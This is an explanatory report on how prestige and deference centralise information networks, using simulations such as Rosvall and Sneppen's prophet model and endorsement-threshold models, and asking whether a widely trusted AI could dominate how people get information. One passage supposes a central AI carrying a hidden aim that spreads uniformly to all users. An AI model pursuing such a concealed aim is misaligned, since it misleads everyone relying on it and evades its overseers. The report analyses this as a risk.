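# Prestige, hierarchy in information networks, and whether a highly trusted AI would dominate how people gather and share information

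## Prestige, networks and what it would mean for an AI to dominate

An information network is the pattern of who gets information from whom. Researchers draw it as nodes, which are people or other sources, joined by links where they exchange information. In many such networks, a few members draw far more questions and attention than the rest. Prestige is one reason, because people freely grant status to someone they want to learn from and then gather round that person. Rosvall and Sneppen (2007), in *Dynamics of Opinions and Social Structures*, simulated agents who gossip and make contacts, and found that "prestigious persons can streamline the social network into hierarchical structures around themselves". One agent with enough of this power, whom they called the prophet, pulled the whole network into a single hierarchy.

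Their paper does not discuss AI, but it raises a question about it. People now ask AI systems many questions that they would once have asked a colleague, a doctor or a search engine. If a great many people came to trust one system, would the network through which they gather and share information reorganise around it, as the simulated network did around the prophet? The answer depends on whether trust in an AI works like prestige among people, and on what "dominate" means, which is not obvious.

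### Ten people who ask each other for advice

In 1990 David Krackhardt, who studies social networks, published a fictional network of ten people and 18 links that illustrates the basic terms. The names below are the traditional ones, taken from the *krackhardt_kite_graph* page in the manual for NetworkX, a network-analysis program. Suppose each link means that two people ask each other for advice.

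| Person | Exchanges advice with | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Andre | Beverley, Carol, Diane, Fernando | 4 |
| Beverley | Andre, Diane, Ed, Garth | 4 |
| Carol | Andre, Diane, Fernando | 3 |
| Diane | Andre, Beverley, Carol, Ed, Fernando, Garth | 6 |
| Ed | Beverley, Diane, Garth | 3 |
| Fernando | Andre, Carol, Diane, Garth, Heather | 5 |
| Garth | Beverley, Diane, Ed, Fernando, Heather | 5 |
| Heather | Fernando, Garth, Ike | 3 |
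| Ike | Heather, Jane | 2 |
| Jane | Ike | 1 |

A hub is a node with far more links than most others. Diane, with six links, is the closest to a hub here, though a mild one. Heather has only three links, yet anything that passes between Ike or Jane and the other seven has to go through her.

People also change whom they consult, which network researchers call rewiring. Suppose Heather wants to ask Diane directly, and Garth, who knows them both, introduces them. Heather then introduces Ike to Diane, and Ike introduces Jane to Diane. Time is limited, so three older links lapse: Heather's with Fernando, Heather's with Garth, and Jane's with Ike. The group still has 18 links, but Diane is now linked to all nine others. Before, she was on the only shortest route between just one pair of other people, Carol and Ed. Now she is on the only shortest route for 21 of the 36 pairs. Without anyone planning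 it, the group has become a hierarchy, an arrangement in which attention or deference flows mostly towards a few nodes at the top.

Rosvall and Sneppen's agents make new links in much the same way, through a friend's friend, but their model adds a reason for wanting to reach Diane. Agents try to get closer to whoever they have been hearing about, and their links determine whom they hear about. A model with this feedback between links and attention is an adaptive network. The feedback could turn a small lead into a large one.

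### Why people grant prestige

The prophet's power is assumed in the simulation. The usual starting point for explaining how real people come to have such power is Henrich and Gil-White's theory in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). Humans learn most of what they need from one another, and in their theory, natural selection therefore favoured learners who identified and copied the most successful people around them.

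Copying someone well takes time spent close to them. A good hunter's results may come from how he makes his bow, tracks, approaches the animal, or even sleeps and eats, and a learner who watches from a distance will miss most of this. So in exchange for access, learners show respect, offer help that nobody asked for, and let the skilled person off some ordinary obligations. Henrich and Gil-White call this freely conferred deference.

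Once many people behave this way, their deference becomes public information. A newcomer may be unable to judge who hunts best, since luck plays a large part in any one hunt, but can easily see whom everybody else listens to. Copying that person is often a sensible shortcut. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, a review of the evidence, call such signs second-order cues because they come from other learners' behaviour. First-order cues come from the person being copied, and include age, job title, clothes and a confident manner. Confidence is the easiest of these to fake and may be the most relevant to AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points to research in which people relied on a witness's expressed confidence despite contradictions in the account, and suggests that AI output may be compelling for the same reason.

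The shortcut reinforces itself, because each person who follows the crowd adds to the crowd that the next person sees. Robin Watson, who studies prestige, describes this as a snowball effect in ASU News' *From leadership to influencers* (2026), and adds that it need not be a bad thing if the people at the top have useful information. That is a fairly big assumption. The theory also predicts that influence will spread to subjects the prestigious person knows nothing special about, because a learner who cannot tell which habits cause success does best to copy them all. Jiménez and Mesoudi briefly mention a natural limit: when too many people defer to the same person, each gets little of that person's time, and deferring is no longer worthwhile.

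People can also win status by force. They harm or threaten others, who submit out of fear. Other primates use this strategy too, whereas Henrich and Gil-White think prestige is probably unique to humans, though some researchers dispute this. According to *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013), both strategies can succeed. Researchers in this field call status won by force "dominance", but an AI could dominate a network without threatening anyone. From here on, "force" therefore refers to the coercive kind of status, and "dominance" means a leading share of something, whoever holds it and however they got it.

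Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, conclude from simulations and an experiment that people seeking good information can produce very unequal influence without coercion. An AI system that people consult because they find it useful could gain outsized influence in the same way, so the absence of force is not reassuring.

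How well prestige tracks skill is much less settled. Jiménez and Mesoudi review several field studies and find it hard to draw an overall conclusion from them. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, one team found no relation between men's knowledge of medicinal plants and whether villagers named them as important for their personal qualities. Another team found that good Tsimane hunters got more respect, but no more say in community disputes. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, a hunter's reputation predicted three of four measured abilities. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, a study of existing community groups, found hierarchies of both kinds but no connection between either kind and knowledge of the task at hand.

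Chellappoo (2021) raises a different objection, arguing that the results of two studies cited as evidence for a prestige bias fit equally well with people simply pursuing their goals.

The weak evidence on skill does little to rule out dominance by an AI, because a network can centralise whenever people follow those whom others follow, even if the person at the centre knows nothing. It matters more for whether the result would be any good. Chellappoo's objection is probably a stronger reason to doubt that an AI would dominate, because people who choose their sources to serve a goal, unlike people who only imitate others, have a reason to leave a source once it stops serving that goal.

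### Three things a source can dominate

A source may get the most attention, have the most influence on what people believe, or control how people reach one another's information. These are different advantages, but they are easy to confuse because a village elder or a famous scientist may well have all three.

Attention is the simplest to measure, as the share of people's questions, visits or thoughts that goes to the source. A useful summary is the effective number of sources, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Someone who takes 70% of her questions to one adviser and 10% to each of three others has four sources by a plain count, but an effective number of 1 / (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.9. The figure approaches 1 as her questions concentrate on a single source.

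One measure of influence on belief is the influence weight, the share of a group's long-run opinion that comes from one member's starting opinion. For example, if raising one member's first guess of a price by $10 would raise the group's final estimate by $4, that member's weight is 0.4.

People who stand between others in a network control the routes between them. LibreTexts' *Betweenness Centrality* gives the example of a request that must pass through several people to reach a university's chancellor. Any of them can delay or stop it, but a second channel would make the sender less dependent on them.

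Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, distinguished three meanings of "central". The standard measures for them are how many links a person has, how many steps separate that person from everyone else, and how often the person lies between others. Krackhardt's ten-person network is a favourite teaching case because different people rank first on each measure. Diane has the most links. Fernando and Garth are closest to everyone, at an average of 1.56 steps against Diane's 1.67. Heather lies between others most often. According to RDocumentation's *Krackhardt's kite*, no smaller network has a different person ranked first on each measure.

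Freeman's measures describe people's positions in a network, but position alone does not determine who changes whose mind. Suppose the ten people, connected as they were before the rewiring, want to know whether a new supplier is reliable. Diane's friends ask her, as they usually do. She has no view of her own, so she asks Garth and passes on his answer, and they all accept it. Heather hears the same from Garth and tells Ike, who tells Jane. Diane gets the most attention, but every opinion in the group comes from Garth, so his influence weight on this question is 1 and hers is 0. Heather is neither the most popular person nor the source of the opinion, yet she could have kept Garth's answer from Ike and Jane by saying nothing. She is on every route between 14 of the 36 pairs of other people.

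*Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers* (2024) analysed 55 million posts and 520 million reposts on Twitter. It found that a small group of highly influential users accounted for about half of the flow of information in chains of reposts, where they were passing on what other people had written.

An AI system could likewise have some of these kinds of influence without the others. It might answer most of a population's questions but change few minds, because users ask it mainly for recipes and code, or discount what it tells them on matters they care about. It might have few admirers but still be on the routes by which information passes between people, because it summarises the messages and documents they send one another. It might also both inform people directly and change how information flows among them, as *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase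 the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports of chatbots fitted to individual users. Figures on how many people use a system are therefore evidence of attention, but it takes further argument to show that the system changes beliefs or is on those routes.

### Why one centre would matter

Reliance on a single central source is a large-scale risk because a fault in it would reach everyone who uses it at the same time. Suppose ten people each consult a separate adviser, and each adviser is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. Six or more of the ten people will then be wrong together on about one question in 7,000. If all ten consult the same adviser, they will all be wrong together on one question in ten. They also can't check the answer by asking their neighbours, who got it from the same place. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) makes this point about AI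 labels that rate the credibility of online posts, noting that agreement in a crowd may reflect either a lot of independent human evidence or the same AI prediction repeated many times. A hidden aim would spread in the same way, whether a developer or an intruder put it there or it arose in training, and it would be harder to notice because the errors would all lean one way. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which examines people letting AI form their beliefs for them, treats the size and even the direction of the effects as open, but holds that the scale and uniformity of today's systems are reason enough to investigate.

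Whether any of this is likely depends on a chain of steps, several of which could fail. The prophet simulation comes first because the comparison with AI relies on it. The next questions are how strong deference has to be before one centre takes over, and whether real people behave like the simulated ones. It makes sense to put an AI in the leader's place only after that, and the comparison then needs correcting, because an AI differs from a prestigious person and choosing between an AI and a friend differs from choosing between two friends. Models of belief that include an AI source address influence more directly, and data on current use show how far things have gone. The dangers, the measures against them and an overall judgement come last.

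## How one prestigious agent reorganises a simulated network

The prophet model in *Dynamics of Opinions and Social Structures* is one of a family of models that the physicists Martin Rosvall and Kim Sneppen developed over several papers. In all of them, agents gossip with their contacts and use what they hear to work out roughly where others are in the network. In most of them, the agents also use this picture to make better contacts. *Reinforced communication and social navigation generate groups in model networks* (Rosvall and Sneppen, 2008) leaves out the prophet but gives the clearest account of the rules.

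The paper's example is a PhD student looking for a research job. After years of working with her supervisor, she shares the supervisor's interests, and she will probably go to one of the supervisor's scientific friends. The supervisor has influenced both what she wants and whom she can reach, and the model includes both effects.

The main simulations have 100 agents and 150 links, so the average agent has three contacts. The agents can talk only about one another, and their only aim is to stay up to date on the agents who interest them.

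### What an agent remembers

Each agent keeps three lists. The first records which contact supplied the latest news about each other agent, and the second records how old that news is. The third is the interest memory, a long list of names in which the same name can appear many times. To choose a subject of conversation, an agent picks an entry from this list at random. If Diane's name fills 30 of 1,000 entries, the agent will choose Diane 3% of the time.

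Agents track the age of news because they can't see the network and need some way to judge whose news is better. News about Diane is new when it leaves Diane and gets older as it passes from agent to agent, so fresh news has usually come by a short route. In *Self-Assembly of Information in Networks*, Rosvall and Sneppen compared this method with the more obvious one of counting the steps to the person in question, using 1,000 agents and 2,000 links. Counting steps worked perfectly as long as the links stayed the same, but agents preferred a count that was too low to any correct one, so a single error did permanent damage. When Rosvall and Sneppen reshuffled every link, the agents who went by age had a reliable picture again after a few rounds of conversation, while those who counted steps did not recover.

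### A conversation and a new contact

The simulation repeats two kinds of event many times. We can work through them by hand using the ten-person network from the previous section, as it was before the rewiring.

In a communication event, two linked agents talk about a third, whose name comes from an interest memory. Suppose Heather and Garth talk about Diane. Heather's latest news of Diane is five rounds old and came from Fernando, while Garth's is one round old and came from Diane herself. Heather drops her version, records Garth as her source on Diane, and records the news as one round old. Both then overwrite a few random places in their interest memories with Diane's name, and a few more with each other's. This makes them slightly more likely to talk about Diane and to want to be near her.

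In a rewiring event, which Rosvall and Sneppen call social navigation, an agent picks another agent from its interest memory and tries to get closer to it. Suppose Ike picks Diane. He remembers that Heather told him about Diane, so he asks Heather who told her. Heather names Garth, and Ike links to him, which puts Ike two steps from Diane instead of three. A randomly chosen agent then loses a random link, to keep the total number of links fixed. Ike relies on memory, so if Garth and Diane have since lost touch, the new link may not bring him closer to her.

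Agents talk far more often than they change contacts. For each rewiring, Rosvall and Sneppen ran ten conversations per link, or 1,500 in a network of 150 links. They report that the results hold with a hundredth as many conversations per rewiring. With even fewer, the agents can keep only small groups together.

### Broad curiosity gives hubs, narrow curiosity gives groups

The shape of the network depends mostly on the interest size, η. An interest memory has 100 × η places. The first 100 are fixed, one for each agent, and conversation can change only the rest. So one choice in every η is random, and the others reflect what the agent has heard recently. Every choice is random at η = 1, but only one in a hundred is random at η = 100.

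When η is low, agents are about equally curious about one another. An agent with many contacts takes part in more conversations and hears fresh news about more of the network, so other agents often trace their news back to it. New links then go to this agent and bring it more news. This produces a few large hubs, many agents with one or two links, and some with none.

When η is high, agents hear mostly about their neighbours, become curious about them, and make links to them. Friends of friends become friends, which produces many triangles of mutual contacts. Few agents look for anyone far away, so a distant hub stops attracting new links. A little local interest helps the largest hubs, but above about η = 5 the network breaks up into separate groups. Rosvall and Sneppen stress that the agents all started out the same, so the groups can form without any differences in taste.

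The second setting is the flexibility μ (mu), the fraction of the changeable interest memory that one mention of a name overwrites. Rosvall and Sneppen compared 0.01% with 1%. At the lower value, about 15% of an agent's interests change in the time it takes to replace every link once, and at the higher value all of them do. Both values produced similar networks. The groups dissolve only at much higher flexibility, when agents have completely new interests each time they change contacts.

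Rosvall and Sneppen use two horizons to describe where attention goes. The local horizon is the typical number of names that share one agent's interest. Its formula reduces to the one for the effective number of sources, with names in a memory in place of sources. The global horizon applies the same formula to all the agents' memories pooled together. In a network of ten closed clubs of ten, where each agent is equally interested in all ten members of its own club, the local horizon would be 10 and the global horizon 100. Similarly, as η rises in the simulation and groups form, the local horizon falls sharply while the global horizon stays close to the size of the network, so everyone still gets a fair share of attention from somebody.

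### Adding the prophet

When an ordinary agent talks to another, its name takes over a fraction μ of the other's changeable interest memory. For the prophet, that fraction is P × μ, so an agent with P = 1 is ordinary and the name of one with P = 10 takes over ten times as much. The rules give the prophet no better news than anyone else and no special skill.

With P = 2, the prophet gathers a group of followers. With P = 10, the whole network turns into one hierarchy around the prophet, and the local and global horizons both fall to about 2.

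The fall in the global horizon distinguishes this result from the closed clubs. Small local horizons are normal when agents form groups, but a global horizon of 2 means that nearly all agents are interested in the same one or two names. If one name has about 70% of the places and many others each have a small share of the rest, the formula gives 1 / 0.7², or roughly 2. Two names with half the places each would give the same figure, but the first pattern seems much more likely because the network has a single prophet.

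So the prophet dominates attention, and because links follow attention, it probably also comes to control many of the routes between other agents. Despite the word "opinions" in the paper's title, the agents hold no beliefs that could be true or false, and the prophet changes only whom they think about and try to reach. Only a different kind of model could show that a prophet can also make everyone believe the same thing.

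### How a small lead grows

A simplified calculation, separate from Rosvall and Sneppen's work, shows why a stronger impression per conversation can have such a large effect. Suppose a fraction f of an agent's conversations are with the prophet, and let x be the prophet's share of the agent's changeable interest memory.

A conversation with the prophet overwrites a fraction Pμ of the memory. Some of those places already held the prophet's name, so the gain is Pμ(1 − x). A conversation with anyone else overwrites a fraction μ with another name, and the prophet loses μx. Its share stops changing when average gains equal average losses:

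f × Pμ(1 − x) = (1 − f) × μx

Solving for x gives

x = fP / (fP + 1 − f)

The flexibility μ cancels out. It affects how fast the memory settles but not where it settles. This fits Rosvall and Sneppen's finding that μ has little effect on the shape of the network.

The table gives the prophet's eventual share for several values of f. The second column shows roughly how many of the 150 links the prophet would need if conversations spread evenly over the links and the other agents were all alike.

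| Share of conversations with the prophet (f) | Prophet's links | Share of memory, P = 1 | P = 2 | P = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 2% | 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 14 | 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 10% | 27 | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 20% | 50 | 20% | 33% | 71% |

An ordinary agent's share of the interest equals its share of the conversations. A prophet with P = 10 gets a far larger share of the interest than of the conversations, especially at the start, when it has 2% of the conversations and gets 17% of the interest.

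Interest then leads to links, because agents use the same memory to decide whom to approach. With six links and P = 10, the prophet is the target of about one in six of the choices that depend on recent conversation, compared with one in fifty for an ordinary agent with as many links. Some of the agents who choose it will link to it directly, and others will get a step closer. If this raises its links from six to 14, its share of interest doubles to 34%, which attracts more agents. At 27 links, it is the target of more than half of these choices. The random loss of links counteracts this growth, because the more links the prophet has, the more often it loses one. The formula does not show where gains and losses balance. The next section covers how strong deference has to be before one centre takes over.

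Individual agents also differ widely from the averages in the table. An agent with three contacts, one of whom is the prophet, has about a third of its conversations with the prophet. Half of its changeable memory would go to the prophet at P = 2, and five-sixths at P = 10. An agent with no link to the prophet knows it only from gossip. This may be why P = 2 produces only a group of followers. The prophet's own contacts are fairly devoted to it, but half their interest still goes to other people, and they pass its name on less often.

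The calculation leaves out the fixed part of the memory, which the prophet can't change. With η = 10, a 71% share of the changeable places is only 64% of the whole memory. The calculation also leaves out gossip about the prophet when it isn't there. If such gossip has only ordinary strength, it probably keeps the prophet's share roughly constant on average, because the prophet's name comes up about as often as it already appears in the agents' memories.

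### Hubs without a prophet

An agent can also become a hub in these models without special power over other agents' interests. Rosvall and Sneppen, in *Modeling self-organization of communication and topology in social networks*, studied an earlier version with 1,000 agents and 2,500 links. These agents had no interest memory. They chose at random whom to gossip about and whom to try to get closer to, using only the record of who told them what and when.

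When agents had far fewer conversations between rewirings than the network had links, their picture of the network was out of date, new links were more or less random, and no large hubs formed. At about one conversation per link, hubs appeared. Rosvall and Sneppen report in *Networks and Our Limited Information Horizon* that, in that case, the share of agents with a given number of links fell roughly as that number to the power of −2.2, so agents with twice as many links were between four and five times rarer.

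Rosvall and Sneppen then let some agents try to get ahead, in one of three ways:

- Chatters talked twice as often as other agents. They gained links, and everyone else benefited too, because news travelled better.
- Cheaters ran their clocks at half speed, so their news looked fresher than it was. They also gained links, but even one cheater made messages across the network somewhat less reliable. If all 1,000 agents cheated in the same way the harm disappeared, since the comparison between any two of them was fair again.
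- Liars gave their news a made-up age, typical of news about someone only a couple of steps away. A few of them gained links. When there were many, the hubs fell apart and the liars lost as well.

To measure the damage, Rosvall and Sneppen sent messages between pairs of agents and let each agent forward them to whichever contact it rated best. A message failed if it reached the same agent twice. Two liars among 1,000 agents were enough to ruin communication across the network, including their own. The liars were still well placed, with many links and short distances to other agents, but messages no longer arrived.

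Agents in these models gather round whoever seems to have fresh news, whether or not the news is any good. The prophet doesn't even need to seem well informed. In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, people defer because they want to learn something, but these agents learn only where the others are. The number P stands for anything that might make someone impressive, including confidence and fame, and the model would run the same way whichever it was.

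Hubs help the other agents only under certain conditions. In *Self-Assembly of Information in Networks*, hubs made message forwarding more reliable when they talked in proportion to their number of links, but lost most of this advantage when every agent talked equally often. Mistakes also tended to accumulate at hubs, and networks without hubs coped better with misinformation because they offered many alternative short routes. A busy person with 100 contacts would struggle to talk to each as often as other people talk to theirs, but software might not. Jiménez and Mesoudi's natural limit on prestige, that a popular person has little time for each follower, doesn't apply when conversations increase in proportion to links.

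### Noise from outside the network

*Reinforced communication and social navigation* (Mirshahvalad and Rosvall, 2011) simplified the model and added outside noise, an influence closer to mass media. The simulation used 100 agents and 200 links. Each agent had an interest memory of 100 names, with no fixed part, and navigated by the actual shortest path instead of by remembered gossip. In some conversations, noise replaced the topic with a randomly chosen agent's name, which then entered memory. The paper gives television, radio and the internet as examples of such noise.

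The network formed hubs when noise was high and split into groups when it was low. Noise has the same effect as a low η because both keep agents curious about the whole network, in the case of noise by introducing random names. A noise level of 1% corresponds to η = 100. At low noise, two agents in the same group shared about half their interests with each other and almost none with agents in other groups.

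The noise in this model isn't an agent and promotes nobody in particular. It helps hubs form among the ordinary agents, so this result doesn't show that every outside source creates a hierarchy around itself. A source that kept promoting one name would be much closer to the prophet. Rosvall and Sneppen draw the same distinction in the last paragraph of their 2008 paper. They write that random broadcasting to everyone counteracts fragmentation, whereas individuals who use broadcasting to project their own interests onto others "will gain enormously in prestige and emerge as central hubs".

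Mirshahvalad and Rosvall also tested the system's memory of its past. In one test they shuffled the interest memories among the agents and left the links alone. If the agents then only talked and made no new contacts, they recovered their old interests within a few steps, because they were still linked to their old friends. In another test they shuffled the links instead, which moved the agents they were interested in from an average of 2.6 links away to 8.4. Even a little conversation on the way back gave them new interests, so they forgot their old friends before reaching them. Neither test included a prophet, but the first suggests that people whose interest was turned away from a central source might return to it if their links to it stayed in place.

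### How strong the evidence is

The prophet result is much less secure than the results on hubs and groups. For hubs and groups, Rosvall and Sneppen collected 1,000 samples at each setting, over a period long enough to replace every link 1,000 times. The evidence for the prophet is mainly two small example networks, one at P = 2 and one at P = 10. They show that a prophet can take over, but not how often it would do so across many runs of the simulation, how the outcome depends on η, or where between 2 and 10 the change happens.

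The 2008 paper doesn't mention the prophet. The closest it comes is the line about broadcasting, which is a prediction, since Rosvall and Sneppen did not simulate such broadcasting there. The paper is about how groups form, so a prophet would have been a digression, and leaving it out is not a retraction. But it means the most thorough test of the model omitted the part most relevant to this report.

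As part of that test, Rosvall and Sneppen compared simulated networks with four real ones. For each, they chose η so that the simulated groups were about as large as the real ones, then checked whether other features also matched. The table shows how many links the largest hub has and how many triangles the network contains, with standard deviations for the simulations.

| Network | η | Largest hub, real | Largest hub, simulated | Triangles, real | Triangles, simulated |
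|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a karate club | 30 | 17 | 11 ± 2 | 45 | 50 ± 6 |
| Dolphins | 12 | 12 | 15 ± 2 | 95 | 95 ± 10 |
| Co-authors in network science | 100 | 34 | 25 ± 4 | 921 | 1,078 ± 165 |
| Prison inmates | 2 | 11 | 16 ± 3 | 58 | 74 ± 9 |

The triangles match well except in the prison. The hubs match less well, with all four simulated values more than one standard deviation from the real ones, two too low and two too high. The match is worst for the karate club, where the model without a prophet underestimates the hubs. The club's two hubs were its obvious leaders, the administrator and the main trainer, and Rosvall and Sneppen suggest that they probably talked to people unusually often. Adding a prophet might correct the underestimate, but so might simply making the leaders talk more often, and nobody seems to have compared the two.

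There is also some doubt about the word "hierarchy", because Rosvall and Sneppen did not formally measure hierarchy in the prophet's network, although Sneppen had already helped to devise a way to do so. *Hierarchy Measures in Complex Networks*, which he wrote with Trusina, Maslov and colleagues, ranks nodes by their number of links and calculates what share of the shortest paths are consistent with that ranking.

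The answer would depend on the measure. Mones, Vicsek and Vicsek (2012), in *Hierarchy measure for complex networks*, point out that no definition of hierarchy is generally accepted. Their measure calculates the share of the network that each node can reach by following the direction of the links, then compares the largest share with all the others. A star, in which one centre sends information to everyone and nobody else sends any, gets the maximum score of 1. Random networks score about 0.06. But Czégel and Palla (2015), in *Random walk hierarchy measure*, object that a star has only two levels and gives its leader too many direct subordinates to manage. They think a hierarchy should look more like a pyramid. A star of 100 nodes scores about 0.44 by their formulas, and a very large tree in which every member has three subordinates scores about 2.8.

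It is therefore unclear whether the prophet's network is a steep hierarchy or just a very centralised one. This matters fairly little for the question of dominance, because the horizons directly measure how concentrated attention is. It would matter more for working out whether the prophet's influence passes through intermediate agents who could distort or block it.

The general tendency towards one centre is better supported than this particular example of it. In *The Social Climbing Game*, Bardoscia, De Luca and colleagues (2012) used a different model, in which agents also make contacts through friends of friends. Averaging over 100 networks, they found that a star appears abruptly once agents care enough about status. Rosvall and Sneppen put interactive versions of some of their own family of models online, but the online catalogue entry for Mirshahvalad and Rosvall's version lists no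 code, so anyone who wants to rerun it has to rebuild it from the description.

It is harder to tell how long a prophet would last, because P stays fixed throughout the simulation. The prophet never becomes less impressive, and no rival with an equal P appears. In *Circulation of Elites in an Adaptive Network Model*, Jochim and Bornholdt (2025) simulated 10,000 agents with no such built-in advantage, where each link gives one agent political power over another. Hubs with star-shaped followings formed from local rules alone, and other agents eventually replaced them. Those hubs are only loosely comparable to a prophet, since they hold power partly by removing opponents, which is force rather than prestige, but they show that a network can keep producing centres without keeping the same one. Rosvall and Sneppen's agents also cannot discover that the prophet is useless to them and lose interest,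 as people who choose their sources to serve a goal presumably would.

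## How strong deference must be before one centre takes over

The prophet simulation doesn't show where the threshold for a single centre lies, but *Emergence of Hierarchy in Networked Endorsement Dynamics* (Kawakatsu, Chodrow and colleagues, 2021) derives exact thresholds for a different model. No agent in that model starts out better or more impressive than another, so a leader's position comes entirely from the endorsements it has already received.

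### The endorsement model

An endorsement is any act that marks another agent as worth following, such as hiring its graduates or reposting what it writes. In each round, old endorsements keep a fraction λ (lambda) of their weight, and new ones enter with weight 1 − λ. At λ = 0.87, an endorsement loses half its weight in about five rounds.

The remembered endorsements give every agent a score. Kawakatsu and colleagues compared three ways of calculating it:

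- Root-degree is the square root of the total weight of endorsements an agent has received. It doesn't matter who gave them.
- PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, gives more weight to endorsements from agents who themselves score highly.
- SpringRank tries to put each endorser one unit below the agent it endorses, and finds the best compromise when endorsements conflict.

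A randomly chosen agent i then decides whom to endorse. The attraction of endorsing agent j is

u = β1 × s_j + β2 × (s_i − s_j)²

where s_i and s_j are the two agents' scores. The chance of choosing j is proportional to e^u, so each extra unit of attraction makes a choice about 2.7 times as likely. β1 is the preference for prestige, or the strength of deference. β2 is normally negative and stands for a preference for agents of similar rank.

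### When equality breaks down

Kawakatsu and colleagues proved that equality is stable only while β1 is below a critical value. The proof applies when memory is very long (λ close to 1). In the table, n is the number of agents and m is the number of endorsements per round.

| Score | Critical β1 | Extra new endorsements from a 1% lead in old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Root-degree | 2√(n/m) | β1 × √(m/n) × 0.5% |
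| PageRank | 1/0.85, or about 1.18 | β1 × 0.85% |
| SpringRank | about 2 | β1 × 0.5% |

The last column follows from their equations and shows where the thresholds come from. Suppose one agent has 1% more endorsements than the rest. Its root-degree score is only 0.5% higher because of the square root. The average score at equality is √(m/n), so the lead adds β1 × √(m/n) × 0.005 to the agent's attraction and raises its share of new endorsements above the average by the same proportion. As old endorsements fade, the lead grows if this gain is over 1% and shrinks if it is under 1%.

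The three scores have different scales, so their critical values can't be compared directly. With eight agents and one endorsement per round, the threshold is 5.66 for root-degree and 2 for SpringRank, but the average root-degree score is 0.35, and 5.66 × 0.35 is 2. It is fairer to compare how strongly agents at the threshold prefer someone with an average number of endorsements to someone with none. They are about 7.4 times as likely to choose the endorsed agent under root-degree or SpringRank, and 2.7 times as likely under PageRank.

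β2 has no effect on the threshold, because everyone has the same rank at equality. It has a large effect on what comes afterwards. Kawakatsu and colleagues ran eight agents with the SpringRank score, and without a preference for similar rank, one agent took more than half of the endorsements, though its share fluctuated a good deal. With such a preference, the hierarchy was slightly more equal and the ranks hardly changed over time.

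### Why a hierarchy can outlast the deference that created it

Under root-degree and PageRank, equality and a one-agent hierarchy are both stable over a range of β1. The table gives results calculated from the root-degree equations for eight agents, with one endorsement per round and β2 = 0. An equal share is 12.5%.

| β1 | Is equality stable? | Share at which one agent's lead starts to grow | The hub's eventual share |
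|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Yes | None is enough | No hub |
| 4.5 | Yes | 42% | 75% |
| 5.0 | Yes | 23% | 90% |
| 5.5 | Yes | 14% | 95% |
| 6.0 | No | Any lead | 97% |

At β1 = 5, two groups with identical preferences can therefore end up quite differently. An agent that starts with 20% of the endorsements drifts back to 12.5%, while one that starts with 25% rises to about 90%. A lucky run early on, or any other head start, can decide which happens.

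The same range makes a hierarchy hard to undo. Suppose deference (β1) rises to 6, a hub forms, and deference then falls back to 5. Equality would have survived at 5 if no hub had formed, but the hub now keeps 90% of the endorsements. It collapses only when deference drops below about 4.4, which is about 22% below the level at which equality failed. The gap is far wider in larger groups. With 1,000 agents, the same equations show that an established hub can survive until deference is about 85% below the level at which equality fails.

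How strong deference must be depends a lot on how people judge prestige. A root-degree score keeps rising as endorsements accumulate, whereas a SpringRank leader whom everyone endorses is still only about one unit above them. Kawakatsu and colleagues found no such overlap below the SpringRank threshold. Above it, several arrangements with different numbers of leaders are stable, and a group's starting point determines which one it reaches. As β1 rises further, the arrangements with more leaders become unstable one after another until only the one with a single leader is left.

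### Hiring, parakeets and a fraternity

Kawakatsu and colleagues then estimated λ, β1 and β2 from four sets of records. The first covers 70 universities that hired one another's mathematics graduates between 1960 and 2000. Two more come from groups of parakeets, where losing a fight counts as endorsing the winner. The last comes from 17 members of a University of Michigan fraternity, who ranked one another as friends every week for a semester. The table uses whichever score fitted each case best.

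| Data | Best score | Estimated β1 | Critical β1 | Half-life of an endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics hiring | Root-degree | 1.28 | 1.36 | 5 years |
| Parakeets, group 1 | SpringRank | 3.03 | 2.00 | 1.7 weeks |
| Parakeets, group 2 | SpringRank | 2.86 | 2.00 | 0.8 weeks |
| Fraternity | SpringRank | 2.33 | 2.00 | 2 weeks |

All four groups are in or near the hierarchical range. Mathematics hiring is slightly below its threshold, where an existing hierarchy can persist. None has a single centre, probably because agents in all four prefer to endorse others of similar rank. In the three groups that SpringRank fits best, the most attractive agent to endorse is about 0.9 to 1.4 units above the endorser, so endorsements mostly go a short way up the ranking.

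In the mathematics estimates, the effect of distance in rank can outweigh deference. If one university had half of all remembered placements, its score would be about 8.7, against 1.0 for each of the others. At β1 = 1.28, deference would add about 9.8 to its attraction, but at β2 = −0.18, the distance in rank would take away about 10.4. A typical university would then be less likely to hire from it than from an equal. So passing the critical value is enough to end equality, but one centre takes over only if people don't mind how far above them it is.

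The model's thresholds assume long memories, but the parakeets and the fraternity it was fitted to have short ones, which blurs the boundary. The model also assumes that every agent has the same preferences and knows everyone's score, which Kawakatsu and colleagues themselves call unlikely in real systems. Parakeets also gain rank by force, not prestige. More fundamentally, the model leaves out lasting differences in quality. If some mathematics departments train better graduates, they will go on placing more of them, and the estimate of β1 will be positive even if nobody defers to anyone. The estimates are therefore probably better read as upper limits on deference.

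### How much feedback faculty hiring needs

In *The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks*, Lee, Clauset and Larremore (2021) looked for the simplest rules that would reproduce the real hiring networks of business, computer science and history departments in the US and Canada.

In each step of the simulation, a random professor retires and the department hires a replacement. With probability p, it hires from a university chosen at random. Otherwise it follows one of five rules about prestige. Under the faculty production rule, a university's chance of being chosen is proportional to the number of professors it has already placed anywhere, raised to the power β. Under local homophily, only its graduates in the hiring department count.

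For business schools, the faculty production rule matched the real inequality when about 0.7% of hires were random at β = 1, and when about 40% were random at β = 2. No rule gave realistic results when more than half of hires were random. Lee and colleagues conclude that even modest levels of prestige feedback produce strong hierarchies.

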